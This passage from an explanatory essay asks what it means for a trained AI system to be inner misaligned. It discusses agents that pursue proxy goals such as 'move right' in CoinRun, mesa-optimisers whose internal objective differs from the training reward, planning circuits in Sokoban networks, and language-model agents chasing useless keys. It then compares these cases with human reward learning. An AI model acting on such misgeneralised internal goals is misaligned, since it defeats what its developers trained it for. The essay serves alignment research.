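They also studied how regret-based training reduced the failure. One method, PLR⊥, stores the levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible reward and trains on those. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the stored levels. The agent can therefore come to train often on mazes with the cheese away from the corner, even if such mazes were originally rare. In most of the experiments, both methods raised the share of distinguishing levels well above that in the original distribution. When the edits could also move the cheese, ACCEL prevented the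 failure even if the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

Choosing levels only because the mouse earned little reward in them did not work. This method favours mazes in which no mouse could reach the cheese, and mice trained with it did not learn to do anything well. Even with the better methods, some mice had blind spots, which are cheese positions where they failed to collect it. The researchers tested for these in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. The claim that a mouse with blind spots "learned to pursue the cheese" was therefore true for most positions but not all.

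### Do the agent's choices fit together?

A preference should help predict choices nobody has yet observed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with more than 100 agents, each trained to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some then trained on a second object. The researchers placed every agent in mazes containing two objects, usually ones it had never had to choose between, and recorded which it reached first. They tried 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each.

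They then gave each object a single score for each agent and predicted its choices from the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, these scores imply that it prefers A to C. An agent that chose erratically would not fit this pattern. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of pairs. Training had not required any such consistency, because it rewarded each agent for reaching only one kind of object at a time.

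This supports the word "pursue" better than a single failed test could. It also shows how much the proxy depends on details of training. Preferences from an agent's first stage of training often persisted after the second, so C for such an agent must include both stages. These agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour, whereas the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line usually chose the yellow gem over the red line. Both teams used the PPO algorithm and convolutional networks, so neither explains the difference.

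Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, but it also made successful predictions about agents with two. With such a model, a researcher can name the proxy before running the test instead of inventing it afterwards to explain the result. For now the method covers one type of maze and one type of network, and Brown and Young ran each agent's training only once.

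### Every policy is optimal for something

All these definitions refer to some objective other than the intended one, and there is always such an objective. For any policy π that chooses one action in each situation, define the reward function

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns the highest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal for R_π. For example, the maze agent that bumps into walls is optimal for an objective that rewards exactly those moves.

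If R_π counts as a goal, Shah and colleagues' requirement that the behaviour be consistent with some other goal excludes nothing. When choosing their examples, they say the goal must correspond to a "non-trivial task", but they do not define the term. Under Armstrong and colleagues' definition, an agent misgeneralises if it acts like a maximiser of some reward R′ in both training and testing, but like a maximiser of the true reward only in training. As written, the definition does not restrict R′. The blundering agent did well in training, so it satisfies this definition too if R′ is R_π.

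The agents-and-devices test does not avoid the problem. Suppose a researcher adds a reward function for every device, which equals 1 whenever the policy does what the device would do, and divides all the weight among these functions in the same proportions as among the devices. An agent that optimises one of these functions, apart from some random moves, behaves exactly like the matching device with the same share of random moves. The two sums then contain the same terms, so p_agt(τ) = p_dev(τ) for every trajectory τ, and the test can never favour "agent". The test worked on the grid because Langosco and colleagues had limited the goals to reaching a single square.

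An obvious remedy is to favour simple objectives. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes sampling reward functions by simplicity, measured for example by how few situations they reward. It also suggests giving credit to nearly optimal policies, since no real agent is exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a preference for simplicity is not enough to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour when we don't know how rational the agent is. Behaviour depends on both the goal and how the agent plans, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. An agent that always runs right may want to go right and plan well, or it may want to go left and plan as badly as possible. Testing it on more levels can separate "move right" from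 "reach the wall", but can't separate these two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need additional assumptions, which observation alone can't supply.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure with the same ambiguity. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimising a given objective than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse must go left or right to find cheese and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choices is −0.50. For a coin toss the average is −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and a mouse that always goes away from it both score 0.69.

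The measure gives a system a score of zero for any objective that its actions can't affect, so nobody could use it to show that a chess program pursues rainfall. But someone still has to choose the objective, or the set of objectives, to test. "This system pursues a proxy" therefore means that, if we assume the system is reasonably good at getting what it pursues, z predicts its behaviour better than the other objectives that the speaker considers plausible. Researchers can test this comparison, as they did with the permeable wall, but only if the list of objectives is fixed.

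### CoinRun under both conditions

In CoinRun, y is the reward that the code gives for reaching the coin. No convergence theorem covers a deep network trained with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, so the evidence for the first condition comes from actual training runs, which produced agents that finish the training levels competently. Extrapolating from those runs is reasonable if the condition covers only levels like the training levels.

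When the coin is moved, the agent clearly falls short of the best policy, but it still gets past obstacles to the end of most levels, so general incompetence does not explain the shortfall. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward, which is evidence against "reach the coin" as its objective. The result with the permeable wall is evidence against "reach the wall". Of the objectives seriously proposed so far, "move right" fits best.

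It is less clear that the agent pursues moving right as a goal. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate the agent and device mixtures for CoinRun, and a policy that just makes random rightward moves collects nearly as many coins as the trained agent. The best evidence for a goal is that the trained agent avoids monsters and lava. But a sufficiently detailed table could also contain the rule "jump when a monster is ahead", and such a table is a device. The experiments justify calling the agent inner misaligned if "pursues" means that it behaves as though moving right were its goal, but they do not show that the network contains such a goal.

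## Must there be an objective represented inside the system?

Nobody has found a goal inside the CoinRun agent's network, and whether that matters depends on what "pursue" means in the second condition. Two maze agents could both go to red objects but choose their moves differently. The first, a planner, predicts where each route leads and takes one that ends at something red. The second always moves towards the nearest red object in view. In open mazes they take the same paths. If the only route to a red object begins by leading away from it, the planner takes the detour and the other agent walks into a wall. Some researchers would call only the planner inner misaligned.

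### The mesa-objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective function it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching, so the cap is not an optimiser. A trained network that is an optimiser is a mesa-optimiser, and the function it uses to score its options is its mesa-objective. Inner misalignment is then a gap between the mesa-objective and the training objective. On this reading, the second condition is that x searches for outputs that score well on z, and that z differs from y.

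Hubinger kept to this narrow use in 2020, when others were already applying "inner alignment" to any system that keeps its abilities but loses its objective. He called that wider problem "objective robustness". In his view, it may not make sense to say that trained models in general have objectives, but it certainly does if a model runs a search, because the search must score its options by some criterion. The narrow use also gives us reason to expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar conditions, because it computes its actions from that objective. As *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out, no formal result connects the mesa-objective to the training objective, so success in training guarantees little about which objective the search pursues.

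Ngo also prefers to define misalignment by what happens inside a system. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, he warns that focusing on behaviour overemphasises the failures of existing systems relative to those of future, more goal-directed systems.

The narrow use excludes the agent with one rule, however much damage it does. A commenter asked Hubinger about a policy that is a "bag of heuristics" and reliably brings about a particular result. Hubinger said he probably would not count it as a mesa-optimiser unless the heuristics guided something like a planning process. He thought humans probably did count, but not as central examples. A respondent to the forum post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* wanted a notion of intent that covers messier goals, such as internal representations and heuristics that partly compete with each other, arguing that otherwise even humans could not act intentionally.

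The 2019 paper acknowledges in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still repeats the paper's definition of a mesa-optimiser, and adds that a mesa-optimiser could arise from any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one trained only to predict the next word.

### Jan Leike's implicit reward function

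Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, proposes what he calls an almost formal definition in *What is inner alignment?*. It builds on meta-reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to learn new tasks:

1. Engineers train an "outer policy" on many tasks, such as a series of unfamiliar games. It attempts each task several times and remembers its earlier attempts.
2. During these attempts the policy receives observations but no rewards. Only after it has finished with a task do the engineers add up the rewards it would have earned and use the total to update it.
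3. At test time the policy faces new tasks, again without rewards.
4. To improve between attempts, the policy must work out from its observations which outcomes are good. It can do this only if it has learned some representation of the reward function.
5. The policy is inner misaligned if this implicit reward function does not match the desired one on the test tasks.

Leike's example is a bandit problem. The policy receives a list of numbers, o, for each option, or "arm". The reward is f(o), which the policy never observes. The policy has to approximate f, and the approximation may be poor for observations unlike those in training.

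To put numbers on this, suppose that each observation has two parts, o = (o₁, o₂), and that the reward is f(o) = o₁. In training, the two parts are always equal. The policy's estimate could then be

g(o) = w·o₁ + (1 − w)·o₂

for any w between 0 and 1, and it would be exactly right for every training arm. At test time the two parts differ, and the policy picks the arm with the higher estimate.

| Arms on offer | w = 1 | w = 0.6 | w = 0 |
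|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) or (1, 3) | Takes (3, 1), earns 3 | Takes (3, 1), earns 3 | Takes (1, 3), earns 1 |
| (3, 0) or (2, 2) | Takes (3, 0), earns 3 | Takes (2, 2), earns 2 | Takes (2, 2), earns 2 |

The policy with w = 0.6 chooses correctly from the first pair and wrongly from the second. The first choice alone gives no reason to expect the mistake, but someone who could read w from the network could predict it. However, Leike expects such representations to be hard to find because they are spread through a neural network that nobody designed to be read.

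Leike's definition doesn't say how the policy must use its implicit reward function, so it is less strict about search than the 2019 definition. It also covers cases where the policy itself changes the conditions it operates in. He imagines a game-playing model whose toxic language changes who uses it. The new users prefer different games, and the model misunderstands how to win them. He proposes continuing to train the policy on the new tasks, which requires a reward function that people trust on those tasks.

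### Ngo's goals as features that track value

Ngo finds it simpler to talk about goals directly. He defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with the policy's own estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. A policy that never estimates value, even implicitly, has no goals, so it is neither aligned nor misaligned. A final goal still correlates with estimated value when other features are held fixed. The correlation becomes much weaker for an instrumental goal, which matters mainly as a means to something else.

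The game of keys and chests shows how one might apply this. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent could open exactly as many chests as it had keys, and the value of keys would have risen and fallen with the value of openable chests. To find out whether keys are a final goal, a researcher would need to give the agent spare keys and check whether the value estimate still rises when it picks up another one. So even with full access to the network, the researcher needs conditions in which y and z no longer vary together.

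A correlation with value may also fail to explain behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent's value estimate peaked at the wall, but the agent ran through the wall when it was permeable. If the network represents the wall, Ngo's definition could count reaching the wall as a goal, even though the policy does not act on that goal.

Language models also contain something like value estimates. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a probe, a small model that reads a language model's activations (the numbers computed while processing an input). The probe uses these to predict the average score that an automatic checker will give the language model's answers to a question. This is weak evidence of a goal, because a person can predict which exam questions they will get wrong without caring about the mark.

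Ngo's definition of misalignment compares final goals with human preferences. To use it in the second condition, a speaker has to replace human preferences with y.

### Edouard Harris's measure for gradient descent

In 2020 Edouard Harris tried to make alignment measurable in a setting simple enough to analyse mathematically. His optimiser is gradient descent, not the network it trains. The designers want it to reduce a loss L, but it stops wherever the gradient is zero, even if the loss is still high. Harris therefore took its "true objective" to be the total size of the gradients, G.

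He defined an optimiser's capability on L as the average change in L since the start of training, over an endless run:

C = lim (1/T) Σ [L(t) − L(0)] as T → ∞.

Alignment is the corresponding change in L divided by the change in G:

α = lim Σ [L(t) − L(0)] / Σ [G(t) − G(0)].

Suppose two runs start with a loss of 10 and a total gradient G of 4, and both end with a gradient of 0. The first settles at a loss of 2 and the second at a loss of 6. Both have changed G by −4, so they are equally capable at reducing gradients. Alignment, α, is the change in loss divided by the change in G, so it is −8/−4 = 2 for the first run and −4/−4 = 1 for the second. Harris suggested calling an optimiser inner aligned if α stays high when the data change.

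The number depends on the units, since measuring G on a scale twice as large halves α. Harris acknowledged that the true objective was not unique. A more serious difficulty is that gradient descent does not always shrink gradients. If the loss L is cos θ and training starts at θ = 0.1, the gradient has a size of about 0.1. It grows to 1 as θ reaches π/2, then falls to 0 as θ approaches π. Training reduces L throughout, but it increases its supposed objective until θ reaches π/2. A commenter suggested looking for stable equilibria and calling them that, rather than a "real objective".

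Harris's measure is mainly relevant to the first condition, because it describes how far training reduces the loss. A perfectly aligned training run could still produce a network that contains no objective.

### What behaviour alone can establish

On the behavioural answer, both red-seeking agents can satisfy the second condition, since "go to something red" predicts what each does in most mazes. Researchers can check this by running more mazes, without examining the network's internals. But these tests don't directly show how the agents behave in mazes unlike those already tried, so they might not reveal that only the planner can take a detour.

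A respondent to *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* suggested closing the gap by testing the agent in every environment that physics allows and recording what it does in each. Under this proposal, any objective consistent with all those actions counts as a mesa-objective, while a behavioural objective need only fit the environments tried. If the agent's behaviour in a few tests fits X, Y and Z, and it later does badly at X, it may never have cared about X. The respondent cited a proof that an experimenter who can vary the environment at will can recover an agent's reward function, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally and that every environment has the same finite set of states and actions. Another participant doubted that anyone can separate a real agent from its surroundings cleanly enough to move it between environments.

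Looking inside a system also helps to predict what happens when engineers improve it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of its current state, the effects of its actions and the reward it will get. The agent generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates the reward. If the reward model is wrong, making the other models more accurate can lead to worse behaviour, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. A record of past behaviour might not be enough to identify which model was at fault.

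| What "x pursues z" means | How to check it | Does the agent with one rule count? | Basis for predicting untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| z best explains x's behaviour | Run x in new conditions | Yes | The pattern of past results |
| x carries z as an implicit reward function | Recover the function from the network | Only if its rule depends on such a function | The function's values for new observations |
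| x represents z, and z tracks its value estimates | Measure correlations inside the network | Only if it implicitly estimates value | Whether the correlation persists |
| x searches for outputs that score well on z | Find the search and the rule it scores by | No | The scoring rule and the way the search works |

### Planning in Sokoban networks

The clearest evidence of planning inside a trained agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so the player must think ahead. Researchers have studied a type of network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in model of the game.

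Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read the agent's predictions of the direction from which it would next enter each square and the direction in which a box would next leave that square. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving.

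A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's plans. They built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 where a box could. They then altered the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts with agent routes, depending on the layer they altered, and in 56% to 81% with box routes. Random alterations of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time on average.

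These results show that the network forms plans and acts on them, as the 2019 definition requires of a planning agent. But Bush and colleagues did not compare the goals of the plans with the training reward, so the results don't show misalignment.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar network in more detail and finds that it stores its plans in particular channels, which are grids of numbers that line up with the squares of the puzzle. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The weights extend each path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it, and when two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold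 paths lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. They liken the numbers in the path channels to a learned value function, and find that this function differs from the training reward. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the numbers in the path channels do not reflect a path's length. The network still tends to choose short paths, because a short path usually connects a box to a target before a longer one does. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

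Of these findings, this one comes closest to supporting the second condition in its mesa-objective version. It includes a search, a candidate for the value that guides the search, and a known difference from y, though the difference is harmless here. It is less certain that the path numbers amount to a value function. Taufeeque and colleagues call them a value function when discussing mesa-optimisers, but elsewhere they write that the numbers "bear similarities to" one and list several differences. The case also complicates the idea of an explicitly represented objective. The agent's preference for short paths comes from how the search runs, so someone who read only the path numbers would predict that the agent has no preference about path length, and would usually be wrong.

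Brown and Young predict their maze agents' preferences without locating any goal in the networks. Their model uses a few hidden variables, which they calculate by simulating each agent's training. They fit only the simulation's settings to the agents' choices, and read nothing from the networks. Their results therefore support the behavioural version, and would fit agents with or without an internal objective.

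### Goal information in language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text grids to a marked goal square. A probe decoded the contents of the squares from the model's activations with about 70% accuracy, and it usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position, even in the largest grids. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on this decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded one, which suggests that the model sometimes pursued the right goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid.

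On average, however, the moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, perhaps because the probe had to choose a single square for a blurred location. Replacing activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it in all layers at once, at certain positions in the text; replacing them in a single layer had no effect. The probe also decodes only the goal square's location, which doesn't show that the model is trying to reach it. The prompt supplied the goal, so a model told to avoid the square might represent its location just as well.

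The model's behaviour hints at a proxy. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. This could support the behavioural version of the second condition, but only if the speaker can say what y was for a model whose goal came from a prompt.

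Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to separate what the same model believes from what it values. They assigned each state of a grid a value, calculated as a weighted sum of features from the model's activations, and chose the weights that best explained its moves. In new cases, the values correctly predicted 29.2% of moves when the model answered without reasoning and 45.2% when it reasoned first, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Even a better score would not have shown that the network computes these values, because they fitted the values to the model's choices.

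Okcu and colleagues also found cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it. Such a move may reflect neither a strange goal nor a false belief, even though it looks like evidence of one. When they gave the model the opening of its reasoning from a different decision, its move tended to follow that text. Editing activations during the reasoning had much less effect, even where probes could read them well.

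## Does the human brain meet the criteria with respect to its own reward signals?

Collman thought the brain failed his first condition. Turner held that most people are inner misaligned with their own reward circuitry, since they would refuse to wirehead (stimulate that circuitry directly).

### Is there an objective to be misaligned with?

Turner meant the reward signals of what he called the "steering system", following Byrnes's account of the brain. Asterisk's magazine article *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises this account as a learning subsystem that learns from experience over a lifetime and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets goals and supplies the reward signals that shape the learning. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes places the reward function around the hypothalamus and brainstem. He argues that all human desires, even for compassion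 and justice, come directly or indirectly from this function.

Turner reasoned that people who don't want to wirehead are not trying to get what the brain's reward system rewards, so something else must be guiding their decisions. Collman objected that the brain has no reward signal like that of an artificial agent. People have impressions, feelings and thoughts, and then they act. He saw no justification for calling any of these "the reward" if people neither maximise it nor learn to.

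Turner replied that the outer criterion need not be a single number and could be a group of circuits that evaluate and reinforce behaviour along different dimensions. If inner misalignment required a single number, engineers could prevent it simply by giving feedback in several numbers, which he thought absurd.

Feedback in several dimensions can produce a proxy, but anyone who says a policy maximises several signals has to say what "maximise" means. Suppose one circuit responds to sweetness and another to warmth. Without weights for the two signals, a policy that obtains 3 units of sweetness and 1 of warmth is neither better nor worse than one that obtains 1 and 3. A policy that obtains 1 of each is worse than both. So one could say that a policy maximises the signals if no other policy gets more of one without getting less of another. This is a definite claim, though many different policies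 may satisfy it.

Collman then suggested that the steering system's objective was not to maximise its own score but "whatever behaviour the steering system tends to produce". Turner answered with the example of a crude circuit that activates when you are hungry and your taste buds signal sugar. If lollipops were the only sweet things you met while your values were forming, you would learn to like licking lollipops. You would learn to like chocolate, or electrical stimulation of your taste buds, if that were all you had met instead. On Collman's view, the same circuit would seem to have a different objective in each case. Turner thought its objective was always to maximise its own activation, because that is the optimal policy.

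The lollipop example shows a problem with Collman's suggestion. If the objective is whatever behaviour results, nobody can fail to learn it. But Turner's answer only identifies the best policy, which learning may never reach. Collman's doubt about sampling applies here. He did not expect evolution to have given people a way of sampling actions that would teach them to maximise reward, because evolution selected reward signals that worked given how our ancestors actually responded to them.

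### Reward in the moment

Collman had also considered whether people maximise a different y, "in-the-moment reward". On this view, someone works instead of having fun because the thought of working is more rewarding just then, and someone might refuse to wirehead because the thought of it is unpleasant. He immediately called this idea essentially vacuous, because he knew of no way to measure such reward except by looking at what the person chose. If it is measured that way, every choice maximises it by definition, so no behaviour could satisfy the second condition under any circumstances.

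The idea would have content if someone could measure reward independently of choice. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* shows how this might work. The researchers used two gambles, one offering 0.5 or 0.8 ml of reward with equal probability and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml. Both average 0.65 ml, but the animals' choices implied that the second was worth more to them. The researchers then fed recordings of the animals' dopamine responses into a learning model, which also learned a higher value for the second gamble. The neural measure matched the choices but could have differed from them, so the claim that the animals preferred the gamble with the higher neural measure of reward has content. Nobody has a comparable measure of how rewarding the thought of going to work is.

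### Wireheading as evidence

The strongest case for Turner's side is an answer to the forum question *What's the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain's Reward System?*. According to the answer, the brain is "not inner aligned, not even close", and our values are strategies that led to reward in particular situations. The brain slowly prunes circuits it doesn't use, so the circuits most likely to survive are those that influence us to keep using them. If we found a much better source of reward, the brain would have no reason to keep our present values, so those values make us avoid wireheading. This would explain why people resist something their reward circuits would strongly reinforce, although one respondent thought the claim about self-preserving circuits was a strong one.

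Another respondent pointed out that refusing to wirehead might serve the reward system well, because wireheading makes people vulnerable and avoiding it now could bring more pleasure later. The reply was that if an AI did the wireheading and guaranteed an enormous amount of future pleasure, this still wouldn't look like a success for alignment. A further comment was that most people refuse without calculating their future pleasure, just as they object to killing one person for organs that could save ten without doing a utilitarian calculation. The respondent eventually reached a position close to Collman's, which was that the brain's learning process makes simple, local changes to connections and has no intentions. It is therefore unclear what the process is optimising, or whether stimulating an uploaded copy of a brain would count as giving it what it was optimising for.

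People's stated refusals are also evidence about their attitude to pleasure, which may not be what reinforces behaviour. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner says he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals. He guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure. He also accepts that some people strongly value reward for its own sake.

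A more serious problem is that almost everyone who refuses to wirehead has never tried it. Convergence theorems require agents to try everything, and Turner himself points out that real agents cannot, which here supports Collman's doubt. Someone who never tries direct stimulation is like the greedy agent that never goes right, so we had no reason to expect them to learn to choose it. If the self-preservation story is correct, the values they have already learned keep them from the experience that would change those values.

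Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* offers some support for the opposite expectation. It describes learning in a brain-like system as sculpting motivations into an increasingly accurate approximation of the future reward of each possible plan. Wireheading is an extreme result of fitting the reward function too well. If this learning went on forever and covered every plan, the first condition might hold, but humans live short lives and try few plans.

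Byrnes also defines inner alignment differently. In *The technical alignment problem*, it means that the learned value function's estimate of a plan's value agrees with the plan's eventual reward. By that standard, anyone who assigns wireheading a low value even though it would produce a lot of reward is inner misaligned, whatever their learning would have led to in the limit. Turner's claim fits this definition much better than it fits Collman's.

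Turner could also have replied that deep reinforcement learning lacks convergence guarantees too, so if that disqualifies the brain, it should disqualify the CoinRun agent. For CoinRun, however, training runs provide evidence of convergence in place of a proof. To argue that brains meet the first condition, we would need similar evidence about the behaviour that animals and people settle into.

### The matching law and melioration

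About sixty years ago, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed the matching law, which says that an animal's share of choices for an option equals the share of its rewards that come from that option. For two options,

n_A / (n_A + n_B) = r_A / (r_A + r_B),

where n is the number of choices and r is the total reward obtained. Rearranged, the law means that every option the animal keeps choosing gives the same average reward per choice. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* notes that the law describes overall choice in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans. Most studies also find "undermatching", in which animals choose the better option less often than the law predicts, often at a cost in total reward.

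An animal that follows the matching rule may still be maximising reward. If one option always gives 2 units of reward and another always gives 1, choosing the first every time satisfies both rules. Baum (1981), in *Optimization and the matching law as accounts of instrumental behavior*, found that either theory could account for most of the known results, though matching appeared stronger when animals chose between two options at once.

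Melioration is a process that could produce matching: the animal moves towards whichever option currently pays more. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives the formal version, due to William Vaughan and Herrnstein. If x is the share of choices given to A, and v_A and v_B are the current average payoffs, then

dx/dt = f(v_A − v_B),

where f is an increasing function and f(0) = 0. The share of A therefore grows when A pays more and shrinks when it pays less.

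Suppose A pays 4 − 3x and B pays 3 − 3x. Choosing A more often lowers both payoffs, much as a habit can make everything else less enjoyable too. The difference between them is always 1, so dx/dt = f(1) is always positive and the learner ends at x = 1. Its average payoff is

x(4 − 3x) + (1 − x)(3 − 3x) = 3 − 2x.

| Share of choices given to A | A pays | B pays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
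| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The learner ends up earning 1, although it could earn 3 by choosing only B. It tries both options along the way and always moves towards the better-paying one, so bad luck in exploration does not explain the result. Melioration responds only to the direct gain of 1 from replacing a B with an A, and not to the loss of 3 that occurs because both options now pay less. Together, the gain and loss give the average payoff a slope of −2.

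The same behaviour could be optimal for a different y. Suppose payoffs fall as A's share of the last ten choices rises, so that choosing A now adds 1 to the current payoff and takes 0.3 off each of the next ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of those losses is 1.76, which exceeds the gain of 1, so B is the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.7, it is only 0.68, so the best policy is to choose A every time. Anyone who says that this learner failed to maximise "reward" has to specify the discount factor for later rewards.

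### What pigeons and people settle into

Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, tested melioration against maximisation using pigeons that divided their time between two keys. In the first condition, both theories predicted that the pigeons would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right key, and they did. Vaughan then changed the payoffs so that melioration predicted a shift to between 75% and 87.5%, and the pigeons shifted as predicted. FORRT's replication database entry, *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*, lists a successful replication from 2018, in which most pigeons followed the changes in local payoffs.

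Herrnstein (1993) looked for the conditions that lead people to maximise. Later studies found that the answer depends on the task. Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice*, report four experiments in which choosing the higher immediate payoff could reduce future payoffs. People chose in line with maximisation when the options differed in the size of their payoffs, but meliorated when the options differed in the probability of a payoff. Practice without rewards could overcome the melioration.

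Neth, Sims and Gray, in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, expected people to do better if they received frequent feedback on how their earnings compared with the best possible. But 19 of their 22 participants showed a clear bias towards melioration, whatever feedback they received. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, later argued that this may be rational for someone who does not know how the environment works. It is hard to learn from experience that a choice lowers later payoffs, and a sensible learner may attribute the decline to something else.

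People can also come close to the optimum. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, Schweighofer and colleagues repeatedly gave people a choice between 5 yen soon and 20 yen later, within a fixed total time. The delays varied, and participants had to judge them from a pattern of small patches on the screen. According to *Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments*, the participants' choices approached the strategy that earns the most.

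These experiments have an advantage over arguments about wireheading, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can calculate the best policy. But they measure money or food, not the activity of the brain's steering system. They are also short, and practice affected the results in Tunney and Shanks's study, so behaviour at the end of a session may not show where learning would eventually settle. Still, they give no general support to the claim that human learning leads to the greatest total reward. When the bad effects of a choice are delayed, people often settle on a worse policy, even with help.

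### Why the same learner may match or maximise

Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved a general result about the two parts of the slope in the example above. The average reward changes with the learner's choice probabilities because the learner chooses some options more often and because its past choices change how much reward each option gives. A learner that looks for the point where the average stops rising, but ignores the second effect, ends at matching, whatever algorithm it uses.

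In their example, the probability of reward depends on the current choice and the one before it.

| Current choice | After option 1 | After option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A learner that ignores its previous choice and picks option 1 with probability p gets an average of 1 − p from option 1 and 0.4 − 0.2p from option 2. These are equal at p = 0.75, so matching earns 0.25. The best such learner uses p = 0.25 and earns 0.45. A learner that remembers its last choice can alternate and earn (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

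Sakai and Fukai simulated several learning rules on this task. Melioration ended at matching, and so did the actor-critic method, which is widely used in engineering and trains a policy using learned reward predictions. Q-learning without a record of past choices did not match, and in its least random setting it settled on option 2 alone, which earns 0.4.

They then set a task in which rewards depended on the two previous choices. An actor-critic learner that tracked both choices earned the highest possible average reward, while learners that tracked one or neither earned less. The rewards and the learning rule were the same for all three, so whether the first condition held depended on which previous choices the learner treated as part of its current situation.

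For the brain, C must therefore include what a person notices and remembers. Someone who tracks how often they have recently chosen A can learn that A reduces their total payoff, but someone who attends only to the latest payoff may never find out. Collman's emphasis on sampling was too narrow, since a learner can try every option repeatedly and still not learn to maximise.

### Dopamine as a training signal

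If the brain ran a known reinforcement learning algorithm, we could ask where that algorithm leads. The leading candidate comes from work on dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, review the idea that it carries a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the reward expected from the previous situation, and V(s′) is the reward expected from the new one. In recordings from monkeys published in 1997, between 55% and 80% of dopamine neurons behaved much like δ. They fired more after an unexpected reward, kept the same firing rate after a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

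Causal evidence from rats also shows that dopamine acts as a training signal in at least some kinds of learning. A rat that has learned that one cue predicts food normally learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because it already expects the food. Stimulating the rat's dopamine neurons was enough to restore learning about the second cue. Inhibiting these neurons had the effect of a negative prediction error.

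However, a prediction error measures how wrong an expectation was, not how much reward the animal could have earned. The learner that always chooses A receives a reward of 1 and comes to expect it. Its prediction error is then zero, so the signal does not push it towards B, which would have earned it 3.

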